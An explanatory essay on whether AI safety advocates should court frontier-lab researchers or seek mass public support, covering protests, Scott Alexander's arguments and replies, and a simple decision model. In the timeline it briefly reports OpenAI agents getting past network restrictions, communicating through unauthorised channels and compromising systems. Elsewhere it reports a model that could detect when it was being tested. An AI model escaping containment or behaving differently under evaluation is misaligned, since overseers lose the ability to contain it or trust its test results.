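# Whether AI safety advocates should court sympathetic AI researchers or win broad public support

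## The choice facing AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates campaign, lobby or argue for safer or slower development of artificial intelligence (AI), mainly out of concern about catastrophic risk. They disagree about whom they need to persuade. Some work with the researchers and executives whose views are closest to their own. Others try to mobilise the public to put pressure on governments, even if this antagonises AI companies.

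Suppose an advocate has one year and $1 million. She could spend both on talking to researchers at frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such conversations are cheap to arrange. Dony Christie, a community organiser, held a picnic in a San Francisco park that he chose because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. Marketplace, an American radio programme on business, reported that a couple of dozen people came during the afternoon and discussed a slowdown in AI development over chips and cookies. They worked at start-ups, large technology firms, research non-profits and activist groups. A million dollars would pay for many such picnics and for staff to follow them up.

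Winning over voters costs more than winning over researchers. Public First, a political funding group that backs candidates in favour of stricter AI regulation, spent $15 million on a single congressional primary in New York in June 2026, and its candidate lost, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The advocate's $1 million would have been a fifteenth of that. A researcher may change how one company trains or tests a model, whereas a legislature can bind every company at once, but only if a majority acts.

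### The parties and the basic terms

The inside game means seeking change through people who already hold power, such as company staff, executives and officials. The outside game means putting pressure on those people through voters, protest, the press or campaigns. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, most past advocacy belongs to the inside game, with advocates taking safety jobs at frontier companies, posts in government, or places at think tanks from which they could lobby for caution.

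At the AI companies, capabilities researchers make AI systems more powerful, while safety researchers try to make them controllable. Non-profits also work on AI safety outside the companies, including METR, which evaluates frontier models, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago. Much of their money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into work on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

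Groups that seek broad public support include PauseAI, which has branches in the United States and Britain, and Stop the AI Race, which Michaël Trazzi founded and which organises marches on company offices. Whether advocates court researchers or the public, they face a well-financed opponent, Leading the Future. It is a network of super PACs (American political funds that may spend without limit) whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

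Most of these advocates fear existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Many think it is most likely to come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human involvement. Africanews (2026) reported that protesters outside Anthropic in November 2026 carried signs reading "Ban RSI". The usual demand on such signs is a pause, meaning a halt or slowdown in frontier AI development. A pause can be unilateral, undertaken by one company, or coordinated among several or all of them. This distinction matters throughout the debate because, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), people inside the industry increasingly say that a slowdown may be necessary but that no company can realistically slow down alone.

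### Whom to address, in what tone, and for what

The advocate with the million dollars must decide whom to address, what tone to take, and what to ask for. Cases from 2025 and 2026 don't fit the common assumption that talking to company staff means politely making a modest request, while marching means angrily demanding that everything be shut down.

Advocates have used different tones to press AI companies and to win over their employees. In September 2025 Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He told Transformer that the way to press a company was to come every day, "actually being annoying". According to Stop The AI Race (2026), the main demand of the DeepMind protest that month was a conditional pause, in which a company commits to stop if the others do. A march through San Francisco on 11 July 2026 also pushed for a conditional pause, but *You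 should come to the AI protest*, a supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited the companies' employees to it in a patient, reassuring tone. The post told them that they would be marching for a goal their employers had already gestured at, and addressed their likely worries about photographs, career prospects and charges of hypocrisy. It argued that employees, unlike nurses and artists, could say that they were building these systems and still wanted a slowdown. It also warned them that some people in the crowd would be shouting at them to quit their jobs.

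Demands vary just as much among people who address the same audience in the same way. Marketplace reported from one blanket at Christie's picnic, where Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, called safety an engineering problem that better cybersecurity would ease, though she also favoured international cooperation to slow the race. Matthew Khoriaty, who had turned down a job at Amazon for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay, wanted heavy regulation and legal liability for harms. Elliot Callender, who had demonstrated outside OpenAI for more than a month, wanted a complete stop.

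A group can also keep its methods and change its audience. On 21 March 2026 Stop the AI Race marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and asked each chief executive to promise a pause if every other major lab paused. This was close to a common-ground appeal, a message or demand limited to what potential allies already accept. The organisers pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would be open to such a pause. By November the same group was asking Donald Trump and Xi Jinping for a treaty to prohibit superintelligence, AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. Another group might take an equally strong demand to the labs' research staff. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a coordinated work stoppage, starting with a survey of whether employees would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge.

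A protest's demand partly determines who turns up. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined one of the San Francisco marches, wrote that he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general, but was drawn in by a specific demand that the companies could conceivably meet. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the call for a walkout on 20 October 2026, had a much blunter slogan, "Freeze AI Now", and a partner list that ranged from National Nurses United and the Women's March to Food & Water Watch. Public First also seeks public support, spending its money on voters, but it asks for regulation rather than a pause. Its funders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the three men at whom the protesters in March aimed their demand.

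### Why the field began with the inside game

For years, AI safety had too few advocates to hold large protests, but a few dozen people could get to know the few dozen others who mattered most. Safety researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade, and academics mostly regarded them as cranks. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that his colleagues had thought the field "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards a religious recruiter. Temperament may also have steered advocates away from protest. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who truly understand the issue tend not to like protesting.

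The arguments were technical and circulated in long blog posts and closed meetings. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, explaining artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) to the public seemed a waste of effort because the public was not drafting policy. The writer Anton Leicht still sees a wide gap in background knowledge between insiders and everyone else, and admits he has no solution. Others doubt the gap was ever that wide. Akshyae Singh, who trains video creators to talk about AI safety, says he can explain the danger to his parents.

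Advocates also feared that if they told the world superintelligence was possible and would confer enormous power, somebody might set out to build it first. The fear had some basis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the warning to a wide readership and, according to Transformer, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. But the example is weak support for discretion, because the readers who mattered were wealthy technologists, whom advocates playing the inside game would have wanted to reach anyway.

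Personal ties also drew advocates towards courting researchers. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began with founders who professed concern about the dangers of AI, so the people advocates needed to persuade were often friends or former colleagues. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the non-profit from which METR grew, and now heads safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's reporter thought it hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in a frontier company. These ties make it easy to share information but also create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

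These explanations were mostly given in hindsight, and they reflect well on the people who gave them. In a survey around 2024, 17 prominent AI safety experts discussed the community's mistakes, most often citing insularity and overly theoretical arguments. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said in his response that an outsider could hardly tell the stated motives from a deliberate pursuit of power, since the two tended to produce the same results.

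### From the extinction statement to November 2026

- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
- October 2023: President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that included a transparency regime.
- November 2023: The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from the companies and evaluates their models.
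- 2024: The European Union passed its AI Act, with transparency and adversarial-testing requirements that safety advocates had championed.
- January 2025: Trump, back in office, rescinded Biden's order.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million.
- September 2025: Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic that lasted 30 days, according to Futurism.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence.
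- February 2026: Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous, a step that Stop The AI Race cited when it called its first march.
- 21 March 2026: That march drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, by Transformer's estimate, and Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history.
- 10 April 2026: An attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and PauseAI, in whose public chat forum the arrested suspect had reportedly posted, condemned the attack.
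- 11 July 2026: Hundreds of people marched from OpenAI to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, recorded.
- July 2026: During internal testing at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got past network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.
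- Late July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned Washington to back an international framework able to slow AI development.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the danger of AI.
- Late September 2026: Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
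- 20 October 2026: Activists across the United States called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for new laws from Congress, with a rally outside OpenAI that KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats won control of Congress in midterm elections in which voters' opposition to data centres helped shape key races, as Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported.
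- 14 November 2026: Stop the AI Race held simultaneous rallies in about 20 cities, with some 150 people in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.
- 19 November 2026: Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported.
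- 20 November 2026: The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### What each side would count as success

Advocates of the inside game seek changes in what companies and officials do, such as more computing power for safety research, outside evaluation of new models, or a testing requirement in a statute. Transformer credits insiders with some changes at both companies and governments, but notes that the government wins have proved fragile. Leicht also wants to protect the credibility of experts and the public's broad but vague support for regulation. He thinks that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both, and that any law that followed could leave out existential risk. Insiders, for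 their part, have to guard against safetywashing, in which a company uses safety work or safety language to improve its image without reducing the risk.

Campaigners believe that much of the public already agrees with them. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says that a pause is popular and that his group's task is to turn this popularity into action. Campaigners want to raise the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to voters compared with other issues, whichever side they take. Success would mean legislators who expect inaction to hurt them politically and, eventually, a binding law or a treaty. Some would settle for commercial pressure along the way. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains existential risk to general audiences, wants to make unsafe AI "bad for business".

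The outside game can fail by turning AI into a partisan issue, which de Simone is determined to avoid. It can also fail if the movement's more extreme members reduce support for its moderates, which is known as a negative radical flank effect. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says that a radical flank may raise the whole subject's profile, or it may taint everyone associated with it, particularly after violence.

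The two measures can give different results for the same event. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' petition of July 2026, which an insider would consider an almost immediate success. A campaigner would consider the petition a success only once Washington backed the international framework it asks for, and that was still a long way off after Trump's speech in Shenzhen.

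## The argument for allying with sympathetic AI researchers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended working with people inside the AI industry in his 2022 essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* Readers of his posts on AI safety kept asking him why advocates didn't treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. He answered that hostility would do the most damage to the companies that already took safety seriously and give their lead to companies that didn't. In late 2026 he defended a revised version of the argument against people who wanted researchers to resign and companies to stop.

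### The fossil-fuel comparison

Alexander thought that AI safety in 2022 was much like a world in which oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community". In that world, Exxon and Shell would work on capabilities, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would work on safety, and everyone would go to the same parties. Greta Thunberg might get tired of protesting and take a job in coal. Two of the largest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and some organisations worked on both capabilities and safety without a clear line between them.

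People at the companies could defend the arrangement by comparing themselves to aircraft makers, who both build planes and keep them from crashing. Alexander granted that this sounded plausible on the surface. But many safety advocates believe that AI could end the world if its goals conflict with ours, that nobody yet knows how to align it (make its goals match what people intend), and that the best hope is to delay superintelligence until someone does. To them, working to advance AI looks counterproductive. Advocates who copied the environmentalists could be a little cooler towards friends who took jobs in capabilities research, and could press for regulation. Even clumsy regulation might help, since European rules on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had, in Alexander's view, effectively stopped both industries. He ruled out violence and lawbreaking because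 they would be the quickest way to lose all public support.

### How safety advocates came to found AI companies

People worried about AI founded the leading AI companies, whereas environmentalists did not found Exxon. DeepMind's co-founders included Shane Legg, who had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007, and Demis Hassabis, who has said that close to superintelligence it might be best to stop improving the systems and analyse them in minute detail. Alexander guessed that the founders had hoped to gather the best researchers in one place under careful leaders, who could check their work without hurrying because nobody would be racing them. He noted that by 2022 Google was taking away DeepMind's autonomy.

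The press introduced OpenAI as Elon Musk's attempt to keep AI from destroying the world. Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand its founders' reasoning, because a second company could hardly prevent a race and had probably started one. He gave them some credit for making OpenAI a non-profit to guard against a concentration of wealth. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers then left and founded Anthropic as a still more cautious alternative. Anthropic raised $580 million, which Alexander said came mostly from effective altruists and from rationalists, a community of writers and readers with a long-standing interest in AI risk. He still suspected that Anthropic would eventually end up like the earlier companies.

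Alexander took this history as evidence that the two groups were closely bound together and that advocates stood to lose a lot by attacking the companies. The history also supports the opposite conclusion, because each time people who feared AI started a company to handle it more safely, the world gained another competitor. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, thinks one of the harms effective altruists have done was to give early money and talent to two of the leading companies. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks organisations end up hastening the arrival of advanced AI whatever they set out to do.

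A defender of the alliance can reply that somebody would have built these systems anyway, and that careful founders built them better. Some evidence supports this. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) opposes the company's plan but credits it with models less prone to misbehaviour than OpenAI's, and with probably improving some competitors' safety practices. Whether these benefits outweigh the extra competition depends on how fast AI would have advanced without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which nobody can observe. But the history is a reason not to assume that a founder's sincere worry will keep a company out of the race.

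### Who gains when a careful company slows down

Alexander's main premise was that when several companies or governments race to build AGI, each has time for the basic safety work that makes its product usable but little time for more distant dangers. A single team with a clear lead could study those dangers at its own pace and wait to release anything until it felt confident. So he wanted whoever was ahead to stay ahead, as long as they cared about safety.

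A campaign by advocates to shame AI companies, modeled on climate activism, would most affect people who already half agreed with the charge. In 2022 those people were at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where safety was part of the culture and staff mixed with advocates. If these companies' leaders gave in, or enough of their employees resigned, the companies just behind would take the lead. Alexander named Facebook and Salesforce as those companies. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible.

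Alexander asked whether an advocate would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. Regulation might slow every American company at once, but American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, so he added a third option, China in 2048. OpenAI in 2040 would probably at least try whatever half-finished safety measures existed by then, even if they took extra time and money. He said he had made up the dates, and that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform safety research so thoroughly that even sceptics would take notice.

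Given that concession, the argument depends on how long the delay is and how much the companies differ in care. A long delay can be worth having even if a less careful company finishes first. Forecast dates have also moved much closer since 2022. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now expected an intelligence explosion, a very rapid form of RSI, in 2027.

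Estimates of the careful companies' lead vary widely. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month for safety work when it matters. Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If the lead is a month, a two-month stop by Anthropic would put a rival in front, as Alexander feared. But the lead would also allow only a month of extra safety research, so advocates would lose less by giving it up.

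Careful companies adjust to careless ones even when nobody is shaming them. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it can relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. She argues that no company wants to slow down first because every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers. Her main example is OpenAI's model Astra. After finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, which was expensive. The researchers who then tested Astra found that it could detect about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company that takes safety seriously may therefore spend heavily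 on it and still do much less than its own testers would need to judge whether a model is safe.

Alexander objected to shaming companies but not to regulating them. He imagined a coalition of safety advocates, trade unions, civil libertarians, anti-technology conservatives and campaigners against biased algorithms. He was reluctantly willing to accept rules that gave three large companies a monopoly on AGI research, so long as they had to do it slowly. He saw China as the biggest obstacle, and an agreement with it seemed very hard to reach. When he said so to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving the alignment problem, and he conceded the point.

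### What hostility would cost

The essay's remaining premise was that advocates benefited from good relations with the companies and would lose those benefits by attacking them. The companies liked having safety teams and gave them generous funding and access to the latest models, and the teams did useful work. Most people who might later join the field were students, academics or open-source developers, who generally enjoyed AI research and felt neutral or mildly positive about safety. If advocates attacked the industry, these people might come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction out to destroy their way of life. The companies were also open to stopgap measures. Alexander knew of one team that was trying to get them all to adopt a common policy on publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were hearing it out. He therefore found the case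 for breaking the alliance "pretty slim".

One worry is safetywashing, since a company can fund a safety team and invite advocates to talk to it at little cost. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, says the company attracts effective altruists and rationalists by talking publicly about alignment, much as OpenAI once attracted talent with its non-profit structure. Yet he says Anthropic's lobbyists tell officials little more about existential risk than OpenAI's do, and that the company lobbied against making companies' voluntary safety policies compulsory. These are one critic's allegations, but if they are right, some of the recruits Alexander hoped to protect are joining the race because of the friendly relations he wanted to preserve.

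Anthropic's slowdown in late 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a charge. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq, Amodei announced that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one, although safety and security research would be exempt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a sceptical technology blog, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety research. Anthropic's products still came out on schedule, and its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the news, though purchases by index funds may explain part of that.

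According to the same post, however, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. But the company is the only source for the delay's length and purpose, and an advocate who relies on friendly relations has no independent way to check either.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out that the executives who warn about AI were already doing so before they ran AI companies, and many of them before they had any job in AI. This is good evidence that they mean what they say, contrary to the most cynical version of the safetywashing complaint, in which they invent the danger to promote their products or to get rules that favour large companies. But safetywashing is still possible, because a sincere executive can run a company whose safety programme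 improves its reputation more than it improves safety.

### Changing researchers' minds one at a time

Advocates who accept the case for friendliness usually propose talking to researchers individually. Dony Christie's picnic was an attempt at this. In the 2022 essay, Alexander hoped to draw capabilities researchers into safety research. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described the more modest aim of influencing how companies divide their resources. It seemed "kind of trivial" to him that companies would be open to persuasion, because they already had alignment teams and presumably held budget meetings to decide how much those teams should get.

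He was assuming a slow takeoff, in which AI makes large advances every few months for about a year before making them every few days. An argument can influence budget meetings over months, but advocates have few such meetings left if Kokotajlo's date is right.

Others ask something very different of the same employees. Samin urges Anthropic's staff to stop deferring to Amodei on politics and to find out for themselves what the company's lobbyists tell officials. This still means persuading people one at a time, and it costs as little as a picnic, but it asks researchers to distrust their employer. An advocate can therefore court researchers without courting their company.

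These approaches reduce risk only if a researcher comes to believe that the danger is serious, then changes what she works on or what she asks of her managers, and her company then acts differently. The first step may be the easiest. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or some similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey had no question about how they felt about safety advocates, so it can't show whether a hostile campaign would put them off. But it suggests that many researchers already accept the basic argument, and that advocates will change more by discussing what a worried researcher should do than by discussing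 whether AI is dangerous.

Pay and status make the later steps harder. A researcher at a frontier company earns a high salary, may own shares, and gains standing among her colleagues when the models improve. Each gives her a reason to believe that her company is the careful one and that her leaving would change nothing. Matthew Khoriaty took a pay cut when he chose a safety fellowship over Amazon, which gives some idea of what acting on a changed mind can cost. The survey shows that researchers without a company salary worry too, so company pay does not explain the worry, but it does not show whether pay makes a worried researcher less willing to stop.

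The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, told a reporter that some people in the industry want an external force to stop them and feel unable to stop on their own. A friendly conversation would do little for them unless it led to a rule that also bound their competitors.

### "Against SURA"

By autumn 2026 Alexander's opponents wanted more than coolness towards friends in capabilities research. In a post called *Against SURA*, he named their position "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" and defined it as three demands. Companies that take alignment seriously must stop at once, even if they expect the race to go on without them. Employees who take it seriously must resign, whether they work on capabilities or safety, even if they think their employer is better than its rivals. Countries that take it seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI development,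 whatever other countries do.

Alexander supported the effort to win a global pause, which he called Plan A, and grouped the alternatives under Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, opposes Plan C, but his summary of it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) is close to Alexander's account. In his summary, the companies that care about alignment race ahead and widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

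Alexander argued that steps which help one plan can damage the other. Plan A needs an alarmed public, informed politicians and technology to detect cheating. Plan C needs people who care about alignment in senior jobs at the leading AI companies. He thought Plan A was better but unlikely, so a large share of humanity's chances depended on Plan C. A movement that persuaded every conscientious employee to resign would risk those chances for a pause that would probably never happen. He thought the resignations might even make a pause less likely.

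On this view, SURA makes sense only to people who hold some combination of other beliefs: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race; that taking part in such a race is wrong whatever the consequences; that racing uses up time humanity badly needs; or that resignations would do a great deal to bring about a pause. Alexander was more hopeful about alignment than many of his critics. He put the overall probability of catastrophe at 25%, and thought a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. He had no separate evidence about alignment for the second figure, and reasoned only that a world with a really good Plan C would be much better than the one he expected, so its risk should be a little under half of 25%.

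### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replied on 2 November 2026. His starting position was that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop, and should tell others to stop too. Someone might have a good enough reason to continue, but the burden of proof was on them.

He nevertheless agreed with a good deal of *Against SURA*. He accepted that a global pause was the best outcome, that it might well not happen, and that much of the remaining hope lay in what companies did without one. He called this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepted that Plan C would suffer if every careful person and company followed SURA strictly. But he disagreed about the effect of the next resignation or public warning, since Anthropic was not about to lose all its conscientious staff. He thought that a few more people leaving and explaining why would raise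 the chance of a pause and might well improve Plan C too, although he admitted that the direction of this second effect was unclear.

Mowshowitz also disputed Alexander's claim that the rationalist and effective altruist communities had reached a consensus in favour of SURA. He said that even a mild version was a minority position and that few people held the full version. He rejected Alexander's comparison between working at a frontier company and using its products, because one person's subscription adds very little to a company's progress, whereas its researchers create the danger directly. He did not accept the excuse that somebody else would do the work if they didn't.

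Mowshowitz and Alexander were closer on alignment than their tone suggested. Both pictured success as a series of temporary fixes that would hold until AI systems could do most of the alignment research themselves. Mowshowitz thought this was possible, but that it might fail even if done well, and the companies' current performance led him to expect that they would do it badly. He also thought that even if alignment were solved, nobody had a workable plan for a world with superintelligent machines. He therefore considered a 90% chance of catastrophe a reasonable estimate, though he was not fully convinced of it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found Alexander's optimism "extremely wild" because it relied on one group of companies solving the problem alone with a lead of six to twelve months.

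A day later, *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) offered a version of stopping that avoids much of Alexander's objection. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, would have one frontier company announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. The company would move the affected staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if no other company followed. It would keep its staff and revenue, and lose only the time until it resumed.

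Irving also doubted that companies would agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an outright one. A company that made this promise would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped or were about to, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that goes first can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects. This is a problem for the demand that Stop the AI Race made in March 2026, because a chief executive can promise to pause if everyone else does and never have to decide that the condition has been met.

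### Ukraine, drug cartels and doomsday devices

Buterin objected to Plan C on moral grounds. It seemed to him equivalent to the open chauvinism of some technology entrepreneurs, since in both cases a group that considers itself good accelerates to beat a group it considers bad. He quoted Alexander, who in the 2010s had urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are in the right. Reasoned debate is such a method because it favours true claims, whereas violence favours whoever is stronger. Racing to build superintelligence has the same defect as violence, because any group that believes in its own virtue can justify it.

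In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander said he had repeatedly called for a mutual pause, with a pause among the more careful companies as his second choice. He rejected the idea that when bargaining fails, everyone should press the better side to surrender. He argued that a person can think war is evil without asking Ukrainian soldiers to desert, and can want a world without nuclear weapons without asking one country to disarm while its enemies keep theirs. He made the same point about voting for the lesser of two evils and about staying on Twitter.

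Ben Pace answered with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. In another, a safety company decides to build a doomsday device because its rival is building one and its own staff are more upstanding. Pace asks whether an employee should stay at the company.

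The two sets of comparisons assume different facts. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger all of humanity, but in Pace's last example either company's device could kill everyone. Alexander's comparisons therefore fit better if a careful company is likely to make superintelligence safe; otherwise, Pace's do. The Mexican example also includes a government strong enough to stop both militias. Alexander's wars and arms races have no such authority, and whether the AI race has one depends on whether governments can agree to impose a slowdown and enforce it.

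### Putting the trade-off in numbers

Those two disagreements can go into a simple model. Let p be the chance of a coordinated slowdown, a the chance of a good outcome if one happens, and c the chance of a good outcome if none does. The overall chance of a good outcome is

pa + (1 − p)c.

Suppose that a confrontational campaign raises p by d, because voters and officials demand action, and lowers c by e, because careful people resign or careful companies fall behind. The overall chance becomes

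(p + d)a + (1 − p − d)(c − e).

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves d(a − c) − (1 − p − d)e. The campaign therefore helps if

d(a − c) > (1 − p − d)e.

The left side is the gain from making a slowdown more likely, which depends on how much better the world does with one. The right side is the damage done if the slowdown doesn't happen.

The numbers here are illustrative, and none has been measured. If p = 0.15, a = 0.8, c = 0.4 and d = 0.05, the gain is 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.02 and the damage is 0.8e, so the campaign does more good than harm only if e is below 0.025. If the advocate is much more pessimistic about a world without a slowdown and sets c at 0.1, the gain rises to 0.035 and the limit on e to about 0.044. The table adds a third case, c = 0.7, which is closer to the view of someone who, like Alexander, puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25%.

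| Chance of a good outcome without a slowdown (c) | Gain from the campaign, d(a − c) | Largest e at which the campaign breaks even | That e as a share of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.005 | about 0.006 | about 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.025 | about 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.035 | about 0.044 | about 44% |

The last column shows how strongly pessimism about c favours confrontation. The optimist should reject a campaign that removes even 1% of the careful companies' chance of success, while the pessimist can accept one that removes over two-fifths of it, because that chance was so small to begin with. Two advocates could therefore agree on how a protest would affect the companies and still disagree about whether to hold it.

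The model also shows why Alexander gives Plan C so much weight. If c is 0.4, the overall chance of a good outcome before any campaign is 0.46, and about three-quarters of that (0.34) comes from worlds without a slowdown. If c is 0.1, that share falls to about two-fifths.

Advocates can also use it to compare a campaign with friendly persuasion. If conversations with researchers raise c by f and leave p alone, they add (1 − p)f to the overall chance. With the original numbers, a campaign that does no harm adds 0.02, and conversations would have to raise c by about 0.024 to match it. An advocate with a million dollars to spend would need to judge which change she could more plausibly bring about. Some activities might do both, since a researcher she persuades at a picnic may later sign a petition.

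The inequality omits Buterin's moral objection and the belief that building such a system is wrong whatever the odds. Mowshowitz doesn't normally reason in absolute prohibitions, but he said that racing looked to him like a violation of one, while allowing that at some point the costs and benefits must count. Someone who holds the prohibition firmly will refuse to work at a frontier company whatever the value of c.

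For everyone else, much depends on whether e is positive. Mowshowitz thinks resignations and public warnings may improve the companies' conduct even if no slowdown follows. In that case e is negative and there is no trade-off, because the campaign helps whenever a slowdown would be an improvement. Alexander suspects SURA would also make a pause less likely, which would make d negative, so the campaign would do harm and bring no benefit. Irving's temporary pause is meant to keep e small while still raising p.

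The sign of e may also differ between employees. SURA, as Alexander defines it, asks both capabilities researchers and safety researchers to resign. A capabilities researcher who resigns slows her company a little, and her warning may lead colleagues to ask for more safety work. But when a safety researcher resigns, the company loses some of the expertise that Plan C needs.

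## What employees have changed inside AI companies

An employee who objects to her company's work can leave or stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and examined how each affects the other. Managers listen more closely to people who could easily go elsewhere. But where leaving is easy, those who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its most determined critics. Alexander's objection to SURA, that careful companies would lose their careful people, applies the same reasoning to AI.

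### Why the companies listen

Frontier companies depend on a small number of people whom they can't quickly replace. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander valued good AI researchers at tens of millions of dollars each. He thought that if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it to. Staff also know things that outsiders can't easily learn, such as how capable the unreleased models are and whether managers follow their own safety rules.

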